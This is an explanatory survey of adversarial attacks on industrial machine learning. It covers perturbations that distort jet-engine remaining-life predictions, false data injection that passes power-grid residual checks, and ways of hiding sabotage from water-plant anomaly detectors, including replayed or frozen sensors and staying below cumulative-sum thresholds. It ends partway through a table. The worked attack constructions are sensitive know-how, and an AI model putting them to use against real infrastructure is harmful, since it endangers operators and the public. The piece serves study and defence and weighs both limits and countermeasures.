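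*Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning* (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, 2020) compares attacks that lengthen an engine's predicted life with attacks that shorten it. The attacker knew the whole model and could alter all 21 sensors but not the control settings. On clean data, the LSTM's average error was 13.4 cycles. Changes of up to 2% of each sensor's range raised the average error to 45.9 cycles when the attacker tried to lengthen the predicted life and 34.2 when the attacker tried to shorten it. Part of this difference could arise because a prediction for a worn engine has plenty of room to rise and little to fall, but lengthening is still the more dangerous direction. An LSTM trained on noisy copies of the data did even worse, with an average error of 74.1 cycles under the lengthening attack.

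The same group trained a second network to predict whether an engine had 15 or fewer cycles left. It was right 94.6% of the time on clean data, 55.9% when the attacker changed the data by 2%, and 2.2% when the change was 10%. The 10% change in effect reversed the network's answers, making it far less accurate than guessing.

### One pattern for every window

These gradient attacks compute new changes for each window, so the attacker has to keep reading the data and calculating. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Basak, Rathore and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement with a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that the attacker adds to any window.

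Their algorithm starts with a pattern of zeros and goes through sample windows one by one. If the current pattern already makes the model overestimate a window's remaining life by 10%, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it looks for the smallest further change along the gradient that would cause that overestimate, and adds it to the pattern. It then trims every value in the pattern to at most 0.01 on a scale where each sensor runs from 0 to 1. It makes up to three passes through the data. The attacker needs a model and some training data to prepare the pattern, but almost no computing power to use it.

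With the pattern applied, the LSTM overestimated life by more than 10% in 87% of windows, compared with 28% of clean windows, where the cause was ordinary error. Basak and colleagues report average error as a percentage of true life, and for the LSTM it rose from 14.7% to 48.3% under attack. For an engine with 50 cycles left, 48.3% would be an error of about 24 cycles. A pattern built on a GRU raised the LSTM's average error nearly as much, to 46.7%, and a pattern built on the LSTM worked just as well against the GRU.

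The newest measurements come from *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), which repeated this kind of attack on a more recent model, a group of three LSTMs that read each window forwards and backwards. Across all 10,196 windows from the 100 test engines in FD001, the pattern shifted predictions by an average of 65.3 cycles. Of the windows where the engine had more than 60 cycles left, 70.2% produced false calls for immediate maintenance.

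This pattern shortened the predicted lives, whereas the 2021 pattern lengthened them. Basak and colleagues wrote their algorithm to find overestimates, while Arunkumar and colleagues looked only for the largest error. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained their model on lives capped at 125 cycles, so its predictions for healthy engines were probably already near the maximum and had much more room to fall than to rise. The 70.2% figure therefore concerns underestimates, which are less dangerous than overestimates. They assume that a missed failure costs $50,000 and unnecessary preventive maintenance costs $200, which would make one missed failure as expensive as 250 false alarms, although $200 looks very low for work on an airliner's engine.

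Most earlier experiments measured only the attack's effect on the predicted life. Arunkumar and colleagues also measured its effect on maintenance orders, which a large language model, Qwen3-14B, chose based on the prediction. When they gave the model an explicit decision rule, the sensor attack led to a harmful order in 54% of the cases where one was possible. Without the rule, the attack never succeeded, but only because the model scheduled an overhaul for every engine, healthy or not. An operator who compared only the attack's success rates would therefore choose the model without the rule, even though its orders were useless.

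### When does the maintenance decision change?

An error in an engine's predicted remaining cycles matters only if it moves the prediction across a threshold for action. Arunkumar and colleagues use thresholds of 25 and 60 cycles, which they describe as the usual convention for C-MAPSS. In a simplified version of their rule, an engine gets immediate maintenance below 25 predicted cycles, an inspection between 25 and 60, and no action above 60.

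Engine 17 in the 2019 experiment shows what an attack can do to such a rule. The false readings started at cycle 130 and continued to cycle 242. The GRU's prediction jumped to about 200 cycles, while the engine's true life kept falling and passed below 100. To fill in the rest, suppose that the engine failed at cycle 242, that the clean prediction matched the true life (the GRU's typical error was about 5 cycles), and that the attack kept adding the same 88 cycles:

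| Cycle | True life and clean prediction | Correct decision | Attacked prediction | Decision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 112 | No action | 200 | No action |
| 190 | 52 | Inspect | 140 | No action |
| 225 | 17 | Maintain now | 105 | No action |

The attack doesn't affect maintenance for the first 52 cycles, because the engine is healthy and needs none. After that, the attack prevents the inspection and then the repair, so the engine runs until it fails.

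A more typical attack would have less effect. If it added 44 cycles, the GRU's error across all 37 engines under random false readings, the prediction would not drop below 60 until the engine had fewer than 16 cycles left. The operator would then order an inspection about 44 cycles late, but possibly still in time. Some large errors would have no effect. In the experiments by Mode and Hoque, an attack cut the CNN's prediction for engine 4 by 41%, from 132 cycles to 78, but under this rule the operator would not act on either prediction.

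The jump in engine 17's prediction could also reveal the attack. A worn engine does not recover on its own, so a prediction that rises from 112 cycles to 200 is a sign of a problem with the data or the model. Mode and colleagues acknowledge that the CNN's prediction rose so far that someone would probably suspect a fault. A capped model limits how far a prediction can rise, and Arunkumar and colleagues built their defence on the rule that remaining life never increases. The gradient attacks can be harder to notice. The GRU's prediction for engine 17 stayed almost flat for 104 cycles under the one-step attack and 129 under the iterative one before it began to fall, and engineers expect a flat prediction from a young engine.

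### From simulated engines to real ones

The experiments show that networks trained in the usual way can be very sensitive to small, well-chosen changes in their inputs. Five groups found this with different networks, window lengths and attack methods, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model. The experiments are much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do to an airline.

One reason is that both datasets came from simulators, although Yan and colleagues call their two test cases "real-world". In FD001, every simulated engine has the same fault and operating condition, whereas engines in a real fleet fly in different climates and mechanics replace their parts. Training on such varied data could make a network either more or less sensitive to an attack, and the simulated results can't show which.

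Measured histories that run to failure are hard to get, since operators try to service machines before they fail. Arunkumar and colleagues also use data from a compressor on the Porto metro, but it contains only two such histories, and their method of setting alarm thresholds needs at least 19. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning enabled industry 4.0 prognostics*, a master's thesis, extends the gradient attacks from turbofans to a well-known battery dataset and finds large errors there too. The 2021 work on machinery fault diagnosis altered vibration signals, but it attacked a model that identifies faults rather than one that predicts remaining life. These two studies are the closest evidence from other machines, but they give little indication of how well an attack would work on a helicopter gearbox, a wind turbine or a spacecraft.

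The limits on the perturbations also ignore the physical relationships between sensors. A rule that no reading may move by more than 1% of its range treats the sensors as independent. Zhou and colleagues' list of 21 sensors includes the fan's physical speed and its corrected speed, which engineers calculate from the physical speed and the inlet temperature. It also includes the pressure at the compressor outlet and the ratio of fuel flow to that pressure. An attack that changes each value separately breaks these relationships, and a program could detect this by recalculating one value from another. Whether it would detect a 1% change depends on how noisy the sensors are. An attacker could also include the relationships in the optimisation, but would then have fewer harmful patterns to choose from.

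Overlapping windows create a further difficulty for an attacker on the aircraft. Suppose a universal pattern raises a temperature in the last cycle of the window and lowers it in the cycle before. When the next reading arrives, the previous one becomes second to last and should now be low, but the attacker has already sent it high. The attacker can therefore match the pattern for one prediction but not for every later one, unless the pattern stays constant over time. An attacker who can rewrite each window just before it enters the model avoids this problem but needs access to the computers on the ground. The crude false readings of 2019 also avoid it, because the researchers altered the data stream once, before it was divided into windows.

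All of these attacks assume that the attacker can write to the data. To support this assumption, Mode and colleagues cite a US government alert that someone with access to an aircraft could attach a device to its data bus and inject false engine readings. They argue that attacking the flight systems directly is more likely to trigger the aircraft's defences, while small changes to engine data stay within the accepted range. This reasoning is plausible for a patient saboteur who wants a failure to look like ordinary wear, but much less so for anyone who wants a quick result.

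The route also affects who else sees the false data. Crews watch exhaust temperature and shaft speeds on cockpit displays, which stay correct if an attacker alters the readings only on the ground. A crew may then notice that an engine is running hot even though its predicted life is long. A false reading on the aircraft's bus could deceive the crew as well.

Airliners can keep flying after one engine fails, so a successful attack does not lead directly to the mid-air catastrophe that several of these papers warn about. That protection works because two engines rarely fail for the same reason on the same flight. A universal pattern weakens this argument because an attacker could use it to postpone maintenance on both engines if they are the same type and one model predicts their lives.

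## How can false measurements pass a power grid's checks?

False measurements can pass a power grid's main check, the residual test, if they agree with one another. The test catches readings that conflict, so an attacker can pass it by changing several readings in a pattern that satisfies the network's equations.

### Estimating the state of the grid

A grid's state consists of the voltage magnitude and phase angle at each bus, a point where lines, generators and customers connect. Power flows along a line mainly because of the difference in angle between its two ends. Engineers often use a linear approximation, called the DC model, in which the state is just the angles:

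z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m meter readings, x the n unknown angles and e the meters' errors. The matrix H has one row per meter and follows from the layout of the grid and the impedance of its lines. There are normally more meters than unknowns, so no x fits every reading exactly. The estimator picks the x̂ with the smallest sum of squared mismatches, giving precise meters more weight:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

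W is a diagonal matrix containing 1 divided by each meter's error variance. The software raises an alarm when ‖z − Hx̂‖, the length of the residual z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold. Operators set the threshold so that ordinary meter errors trigger false alarms at a known rate, such as 5%. A common response to an alarm is to remove the reading with the largest normalised residual and re-estimate, repeating both steps until the test passes.

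### An attack that adds no residual

This procedure works well against a single broken meter, but Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) found in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* that it fails against an attacker who knows H and can alter enough readings. They set out the proof in a longer article with the same title (2011).

The attacker chooses any list of errors c to put into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes

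(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the test would still flag false readings no more often than honest ones.

Three buses that form a triangle are enough to show this. Take the angle at bus 0 as zero. Meter 1 measures the flow from bus 1 to bus 0, meter 2 the flow from bus 2 to bus 0, and meter 3 the flow from bus 1 to bus 2. With identical lines and suitable units, each flow equals the difference in angle, so H = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [1, −1]]. Suppose the true angles are 1.0 and 0.4, and the meters are equally precise and free of error:

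| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated angles | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.000 and 0.400 | 0 |
| Meter 1 false | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.067 and 0.433 | 0.058 |
| Meters 1 and 3 false | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.100 and 0.400 | 0 |

The readings agree when meter 3 equals meter 1 minus meter 2, and the residual's length is the size of any disagreement divided by √3. Adding 0.1 to meter 1 alone gives a residual of length 0.1/√3, or about 0.058. If the meters' errors had a standard deviation of 0.01, the residual from unaltered readings would exceed 0.02 only about one time in twenty, so this attack would almost certainly raise an alarm. Adding 0.1 to meter 3 as well removes the disagreement, and the attack then has the form Hc with c = (0.1, 0).

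The match does not have to be perfect. If the attacker changed meter 3 by 0.09 instead of 0.1, the attack would add only about 0.006, well within ordinary error. Liu, Ning and Reiter call attacks that exploit this tolerance generalised false data injection.

Control centres generally estimate the state with the more accurate AC model, z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) gives the corresponding attack, a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). At the state x̂ + c, the false readings z + a have the same mismatch as before the attack, z − h(x̂), so the best fit can't be worse. The attacker must know the current state as well as the network model, and an attack designed with the DC model may leave a detectable residual.

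### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs write access to enough meters. In the triangle, any two are enough. Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, but far fewer often suffice because changing one bus's angle affects only the readings at that bus and its neighbours, leaving most of the attack vector zero. On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, the attacker could usually set the estimate of one chosen angle to any value by falsifying 10 meters. When the attacker only needed to cause some error, an ordinary PC took about 0.11 seconds to find a four-meter attack.

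Operators can respond by protecting meters. Securing any two of the three meters in the triangle would leave the attacker with only one, which is not enough for a hidden attack. Early proposals included tamper-proof, encrypted devices at selected points and phasor measurement units. Phasor units measure phase angles directly, so operators can use them to verify parts of the state independently. Chen and colleagues note that such upgrades are expensive. Phasor units help only while their own data are trustworthy, and *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) examines when attackers can falsify those data without being observed.

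Past readings contain much of the information in H, because they show which quantities rise and fall together. Knowing H used to seem the harder requirement because, as Liu, Ning and Reiter point out, a grid's layout changes often, through planned maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sees and alters only the readings from compromised sensors. The attacker does not know the grid's layout or the operator's estimator and detectors. The attack first uses regression to learn how power varies with angle and voltage. It then trains two neural networks against each other. One generates changes to the readings that roughly follow the learned relationships, and the other scores how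 closely the altered readings resemble normal operation.

On an AC model of the 300-bus grid, false readings based on approximate physics passed the residual test 83% of the time on average. The model used a year of hourly demand from PJM, an American grid operator, and had sensors at 87 buses. The exact attack passes more often, but it requires the attacker to have much more information.

### Learned detectors and their evasion

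An attack of the form Hc satisfies the network's equations but may still make the grid appear to be in an unusual state. If the two angles in the triangle have always risen and fallen together, a jump in only one is suspicious even with no residual. Researchers therefore began training detectors on normal and falsified readings, using support vector machines in the 2010s and deep networks later.

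Attackers can evade these detectors with the gradient methods that work on engine models, but the additional change must have the form Hd. The whole attack is then H(c + d), which still adds no residual. The attacker searches for the smallest d that makes the detector classify the measurements as normal.

Chen and colleagues tested this attack on simulated grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses against networks with four established defences, including training on attacked examples. The defended networks classified normal readings and ordinary false data with accuracies of 0.90 to 0.99, but caught none of the optimised attacks. This is a worst-case result, because the attacker knew the model completely and could keep adjusting the attack until it worked. Even so, to hide a large falsification, the attacker had to change it more or make it smaller.

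The paper's own defence changes H by using devices on some transmission lines to alter the lines' reactance, which makes the attacker's copy of H out of date. Small changes achieve little by themselves. If line 1–2 in the triangle carried 10% more power for the same angle difference, the old attack on meters 1 and 3 would add a residual of only about 0.005. In the simulations, a modest change in reactance caught between 2% and 9% of the optimised attacks. A larger change caught over 99% on the 14-bus grid but raised generation costs by 1.6%. Combining the modest change with a vote among ten retrained networks also caught over 99%, at an extra cost of 0.1%. These results assume that the operator changes the reactance again before the attacker can learn the new H.

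More recent attacks generate readings instead of optimising against one detector. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, tested three of them on AC models with 14 and 118 buses. The residual test caught at most 5% of the generated readings, about the same as its false-alarm rate. Among the detectors trained on the older Hc attacks, one neural network recognised those attacks almost perfectly but caught none of the new ones.

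Unexpectedly, the generated readings could be detected because they fit the grid's equations too well. Real meters are noisy, and a network trained to reproduce their readings learns the predictable part and smooths away the noise. The median squared residual was 4 to 44 times smaller than for genuine readings. An alarm for residuals that are too large or too small caught 89% to 99% of these attacks, with false alarms on about 4% of normal readings. When the meter noise was less regular, it caught only 70% to 88%. Liu, Wu and Liu did not consider attackers who adapt to the test, and such an attacker could try adding realistic noise to the generated readings. An attack that adds Hc to live readings keeps their real noise, so this test would not detect it.

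Islam and colleagues gave the defender more help by training ten detectors on examples of all eight attacks in their study, including their own. They calibrated the detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate. Their attack still evaded detection 84% of the time on average, and 82% of the time when only nine of the 87 sensors were compromised. The strongest detector, which also checked readings against the AC equations, missed the attack 74% of the time.

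These physics checks worked much better against cruder attacks. A standard gradient attack evaded one graph-based detector 90% of the time without the checks, but only 12% of the time with them. Another attack, with the same design as one that Liu, Wu and Liu had found hard to detect, evaded the detectors only about 12% of the time even with every sensor compromised. These detectors had been trained on examples of the attack, unlike those Liu, Wu and Liu tested. When only some sensors were compromised, the residual test caught the attack every time because the generated readings conflicted with the real readings around them.

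Even with an 84% evasion rate, an attacker who has to continue the attack risks detection. With one estimate an hour, these detectors would average about 1.3 alarms each on a normal day and 3.8 on a day under attack, so an operator who counted alarms over several days might notice. But allowing each detector more than one false alarm a day is already generous, and a stricter limit would let more attacks through. Islam and colleagues tested one grid offline, with one year of demand data.

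### What would the operator do wrong?

Grid programs use the estimate to decide which generators run and whether the grid could survive a failure. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts and is carrying 95, but false readings put the flow at 80. The dispatch program adds 20 megawatts from a cheap generator, and the real flow rises to 115. Readings that are too high would make the operator run an expensive generator to relieve a line that isn't full.

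Islam and colleagues added up the absolute errors that their attack caused in apparent demand at all buses, and got 22% of total demand on average, or about 4.1 gigawatts. Positive and negative errors almost cancelled, so the attack in effect moved roughly 2 gigawatts of demand from some places to others on the operator's map. The average error in total demand was only about 30 megawatts, so comparing the total with the forecast would probably not reveal the attack. Islam and colleagues did not simulate the dispatch that would follow, and the distortion alone doesn't show that any line would overload.

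Researchers at Arizona State University modelled how an operator would dispatch generators in response to false readings, and looked for the readings that would maximise the real flow on a chosen line as a result. In *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that such attacks could cause overloads on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses, but only after some other component had failed.

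That condition is the basis of a serious objection to this research. Operators run large grids to an "N-1" standard, under which the grid must survive the loss of any one component. Their software continually simulates such losses and dispatches generators with a margin for them. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, reports that attacks designed against a simpler dispatch model caused no overloads once these checks were added. To do physical harm, the attacker had to control a large share of the measurements and also cause a physical failure, such as the loss of a line. The paper concludes that such an attack is conceivable but would take an extremely sophisticated attacker.

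The objection greatly weakens the claim that ten falsified meters could black out a region. The false estimate could still do harm, because an operator who relies on it may believe the grid has a safety margin that it has lost. An attacker could also wait for a component to fail naturally, but would have to keep the readings consistent while demand and the grid's layout changed. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge that experienced operators might notice something wrong during that time.

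An attacker can profit from the electricity market without causing a failure. In many markets the price differs from bus to bus, and a congested line raises it on the side that cheap power can't reach. Mohammad (2018), in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, describes an attacker who falsifies line-flow measurements to change where the operator sees congestion, which moves prices in favour of bids the attacker placed earlier. Investigators would have a record of those bids, showing who gained.

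## Can an attacker hide from a plant's anomaly detector?

An attacker can often hide from a plant's anomaly detector, at least in the water testbeds and simulations where researchers have tried it. Attackers usually hid better when they knew how the detector worked, but freezing a sensor at its average value was enough to defeat three published designs.

### How a detector learns what is normal

Many plant detectors work by reconstruction. Engineers train a neural network called an autoencoder to reproduce the plant's readings, using only data from normal operation. The network learns which readings go together, so it reproduces normal data well and unfamiliar combinations badly.

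In use, the detector passes each new set of readings through the network, subtracts the output from the input, squares the differences and averages them. This mean squared error is the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a tank has three readings, each scaled from 0 to 1: the inlet pump's state, the inlet flow and the rate at which the level rises. An intruder opens a drain while the pump runs, so the readings are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. In training, the level always rose while the pump ran, so the network might output 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.4, and the score is the mean of their squares, (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16)/3 = 0.07. If normal readings rarely score above 0.02, the detector raises an alarm.

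A common threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the scores on the training data, so one normal time step in 200 exceeds it. At one reading a second, that is 432 steps a day. The detector therefore averages the scores over a window, such as the last 60 seconds, and raises an alarm only if the average is too high.

### The water testbeds

Researchers have tested many of these detectors on data from three water systems:

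| Name | System | Normal data | Attack data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) | A room-sized, six-stage treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design | 7 days | 36 attacks over 4 days |
| WADI (Water Distribution) | A physical network of reservoirs and consumer tanks at the same university | 14 days | 15 attacks over 2 days |
| BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) | A simulated town water network, created for a competition | 1 year | 14 attacks |

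SWaT produces about five gallons of drinking water a minute, using the same processes as a full-sized plant. Its dataset contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators, taken every second. In a typical attack, the researchers either open a valve to make a tank overflow or falsify a level reading so that a pump runs dry.

### Hiding with a few sensors

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) took recordings of such attacks and altered the readings to hide them from an autoencoder that two of them had designed earlier. They assumed an attacker positioned between the plant's controllers and its supervisory system. In some versions, the attacker could alter every reading. In others, the attacker could alter only a few, or only those from a single controller, as an intruder might after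 breaking into one remote pumping station.

The white-box attacker has a copy of the detector. At each time step, the attacker finds the reading that the network reproduces worst, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that lowers the anomaly score most. The attacker repeats this until the score falls below the threshold or the attempts reach a set limit. In the tank example, the attacker would report that the level was rising.

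The black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses reconstruction, and can't experiment on it because a failed attempt could set off an alarm. This attacker records normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it and passes the readings from the attacked plant through that network. The output resembles readings from a plant operating normally. The attacker then rounds the states of pumps and valves to permitted values and forwards the result. Altering and forwarding the readings takes no more than about five milliseconds.

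For comparison, the researchers also replayed readings from the same hour on an earlier day. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of time steps under attack that it flagged:

| Data | Readings the attacker can alter | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All 43 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | 4 chosen | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
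| BATADAL | One controller's | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI | All 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 4 chosen | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI | One controller's | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

An attacker who can replace every sensor reading doesn't need machine learning, because replaying old readings works at least as well. If the attacker can replace only some of them, replay can backfire because the old readings conflict with the live ones around them. A single false meter on a power grid conflicts with its neighbours in the same way. Replaying 30 of the 82 WADI readings made the attack easier to detect, raising the detector's recall to 0.89.

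In tests by Erba and colleagues, replaying 70 of the WADI readings, or 85%, lowered recall to 0.55, and replaying only four lowered it to 0.44. These results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that replay hides nothing unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings.

The four sensors in the table are a best case for the attacker, because they are the ones that the unrestricted attacks altered most often. The single-controller results are more realistic, though the attacker could still read the whole plant's data. When the black-box attacker could both read and alter only that controller's data, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. The attacker doesn't need a long recording. With a tenth of the normal WADI data, less than a day and a half, the black-box attack on all the sensors reduced recall to 0.24, which was lower than with the full two weeks.

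Changing the type of network gave little protection. The black-box attack also cut recall from 0.63 to 0.12 for an LSTM detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional detector, although it was not designed for either.

These drops in recall overstate how well the attacker hides. An operator may need only one alarm, and a recall of 0.12 during an hour-long attack still means about seven minutes of alarms. But the WADI detector also flagged about 1% of normal time steps, or roughly a quarter of an hour a day, so an operator could mistake those seven minutes for routine false alarms. This 1% rate is ten times Blakely's false-alarm budget. At the stricter budget, the detector would probably have missed more attacks even if no one had tried to hide them.

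The researchers also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and manipulated the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either attack was used to conceal them. However, the attacker could alter every reading, and the detector was neither strict nor well trained. It had only 15 hours of training data and had produced two false alarms in seven hours of normal running.

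### Frozen sensors and random noise

The black-box attacker above still has to train a network. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tried three manipulations that need only a recording and some simple arithmetic. They replayed old readings, froze each sensor at its average, or replaced its readings with random numbers that had the same average and standard deviation. They tested four detectors that used other methods than autoencoders:

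| Detector | Data | No concealment | Replay | Frozen | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern detector for one tank-level sensor | SWaT | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Rules that software finds in normal data | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Predictor for one pressure sensor | BATADAL | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Classifier for three sensors at two moments | SWaT simulator | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

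The figures are again recall, for an attacker who can alter every reading the detector uses.

In a working plant, a tank's level cannot stay exactly the same for hours while pumps fill and drain it, and a person watching the screen would notice frozen readings. But each of the first three detectors had a gap that let them through. The pattern detector measures how far recent readings lie from the centre of the normal data, and a constant average lies close to that centre. The pressure predictor forecasts a sensor's next value from its past values, and a flat line is very easy to forecast.

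Many of the rule-based detector's rules apply only after an event, such as a pump starting, so they have nothing to check when the plant appears to have stopped. Random noise initially failed to evade detection because it made pumps and valves appear to change state. When the attacker reported constant or impossible states for them, recall fell to 0.05 because no rule covered a state that had never occurred. Reducing the noise to 80% of its normal spread had a similar effect on the pressure predictor.

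Erba and Tippenhauer conclude that the vulnerable detectors had not reliably learned how the process behaves. The evidence is strong for the pattern detector, which accepted random jumps in a tank's level. It must have learned which values are common rather than how water moves.

Freezing or replaying just four of the 43 readings lowered the rule-based detector's recall to 0.01, even though the other 39 were genuine. The detector should have done better, because its rules link different sensors. Partial replay often made attacks easier for the autoencoder to detect, so that network had apparently learned some real connections between sensors that the rules missed.

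The fourth detector resisted frozen and random readings. It is a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal data, and it compares three sensors with each other and with their values 100 time steps later. Without the later values, freezing the sensors at their medians cut recall from 1.00 to zero. With only one sensor, all the manipulations worked. Training the detector without examples of abnormal operation did not change its resistance. These tests suggest that it needed both comparisons, across sensors and over time, to resist the frozen and random readings. Complete replay still defeated it because the replayed readings were consistent across sensors and over time.

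The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers had to rebuild the rule-based detector and the pressure predictor from published descriptions, and they could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT or WADI. Even without concealment, both rebuilt versions missed more than half the time steps under attack, so the originals may resist concealment better. The support vector machine had the easiest task, with three sensors and simulated data, and it may still be vulnerable to attacks that exploit its mathematics, which the researchers did not test.

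### Do written rules limit the attacker?

Engineers can write rules for a plant's physics directly instead of relying on a model to learn them, and many industrial controllers already check some rules of this kind. One of the 23 rules for SWaT requires the first tank's inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank's level falls to 500 millimetres or less.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a recurrent network that worked alongside these rules. The network predicts the plant's next state, and a cumulative sum test adds up its errors over time. The attacker knows the network completely, but learns only whether a given set of readings passes the rules. The attacker uses the gradient-sign method to try to make attacks look normal and normal operation look like an attack.

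The rules caught 88% of the altered data when the attacker changed both sensors and actuators. To get past them, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with many combinations of pump and valve states, keeps those that pass the rules with the least change, then mixes and mutates them to produce new candidates. The results for SWaT were:

| Attack | Share of alarms that were correct | Recall | Accuracy |
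|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| Sensors changed by 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.4% |
| Sensors changed by 10%, actuators also changed | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.8% |
| The same, adjusted to pass the rules | 0.14 | 0.76 | 39.6% |

After the search, the network still flagged 76% of the time steps under attack. The fall in accuracy that Jia and colleagues emphasise is a poor guide to concealment, because it came mainly from false alarms, which made up about six in seven of all alarms. Such an attack could erode operators' trust in the detector, but it would not hide much.

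The experiment therefore shows that rules can stop a careless attacker, but an attacker who can test against them can still cause many false alarms. It is less clear whether the rules prevent an attacker from hiding. The 1% change to sensors alone hid more, and according to the paper, the rules depend mainly on actuators, so small changes to sensors seldom break one. This suggests that sensor-only attacks may often pass the rules, but the paper does not report how often they did.

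Recall is also hard to interpret here because the researchers labeled each time step as normal or an attack by checking the altered readings against their permitted ranges. Large changes to the readings could therefore cause a normal time step to be labeled an attack. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could use the method to damage the plant.

An attacker has to try many combinations to find one that evades the detector. On a live plant, failed attempts would raise alarms, but an intruder who has copied the controller's program could test combinations elsewhere. The plant's protection therefore depends partly on keeping that program secret.

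### Damage slow enough to look normal

All the attacks so far alter the detector's data. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that instead makes the sabotage itself look normal. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward, which here is higher when the actions disturb the process without raising an alarm. One part of the program chooses when to interfere and another chooses how.

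The testbed is a liquid-mixing process run by a Siemens S7-1200 industrial controller. The attacker introduces small, well-timed disturbances that spoil the product and shorten the life of the actuators. Langner attributes a similar aim to Stuxnet.

The attack was much more effective when the attacker knew more about the detector. Across five types of neural network, it reduced recall by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing, by 29% to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. So an uninformed attacker would often be caught. Against autoencoders, however, the black-box attacker who could alter every reading reduced recall by 54% on WADI and 77% on BATADAL. Falsifying readings may be easier than doing harm that barely shows in them, although the plants and detectors differ too much for a firm comparison.

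Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to transfer best to mixing, dosing and filtration, where natural variation can mask small delays. It would be harder to use on fast-moving machinery or safety controls, where a delay of a few milliseconds may break a fixed rule. They did not test whether detectors based on such rules would have exposed the attack.

### How much damage fits below the threshold?

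Recall is a weak measure of security against slow sabotage because it counts a missed attack the same whether the attack empties a tank or moves the water level by a millimetre. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) points out that an attacker who manipulates sensors or control signals can choose how much damage to do, along a continuous range. An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can stay just below it, which reduces recall to zero for any detector.

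Urbina and colleagues propose measuring how much damage an undetected attacker can do in a given time. They plot the maximum damage against the average time between false alarms. At the same rate of false alarms, the better detector allows less damage. They assume the attacker knows the detector's model, statistical test and thresholds, so the measure describes the worst case.

For example, suppose a detector predicts the water level in a tank each minute from the last reported level and the measured flows in and out. Its prediction error has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. An attacker who controls only the level reading reports a value slightly below the prediction every minute, as if the tank had a small leak. The controller lets in more water to keep the reported level steady, so the real level rises each minute by the amount the attacker subtracted from the prediction.

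A simple test raises an alarm when a single shortfall, r, exceeds a threshold. For about one false alarm a day, that threshold would be 3.2 millimetres, and the attacker can take almost all of it every minute without ever raising an alarm. A cumulative sum test also remembers earlier shortfalls:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − b)

Here b is a slack that the test forgives each minute, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, τ. The attacker can use up the limit once, but must then keep to b a minute. Over N minutes, the hidden rise is at most τ + Nb. With a slack of 0.5 millimetres, a limit of about 5.4 also gives roughly one false alarm a day:

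| Test | Greatest hidden rise in one hour | Time to raise the level by 300 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 192 mm | About 1½ hours |
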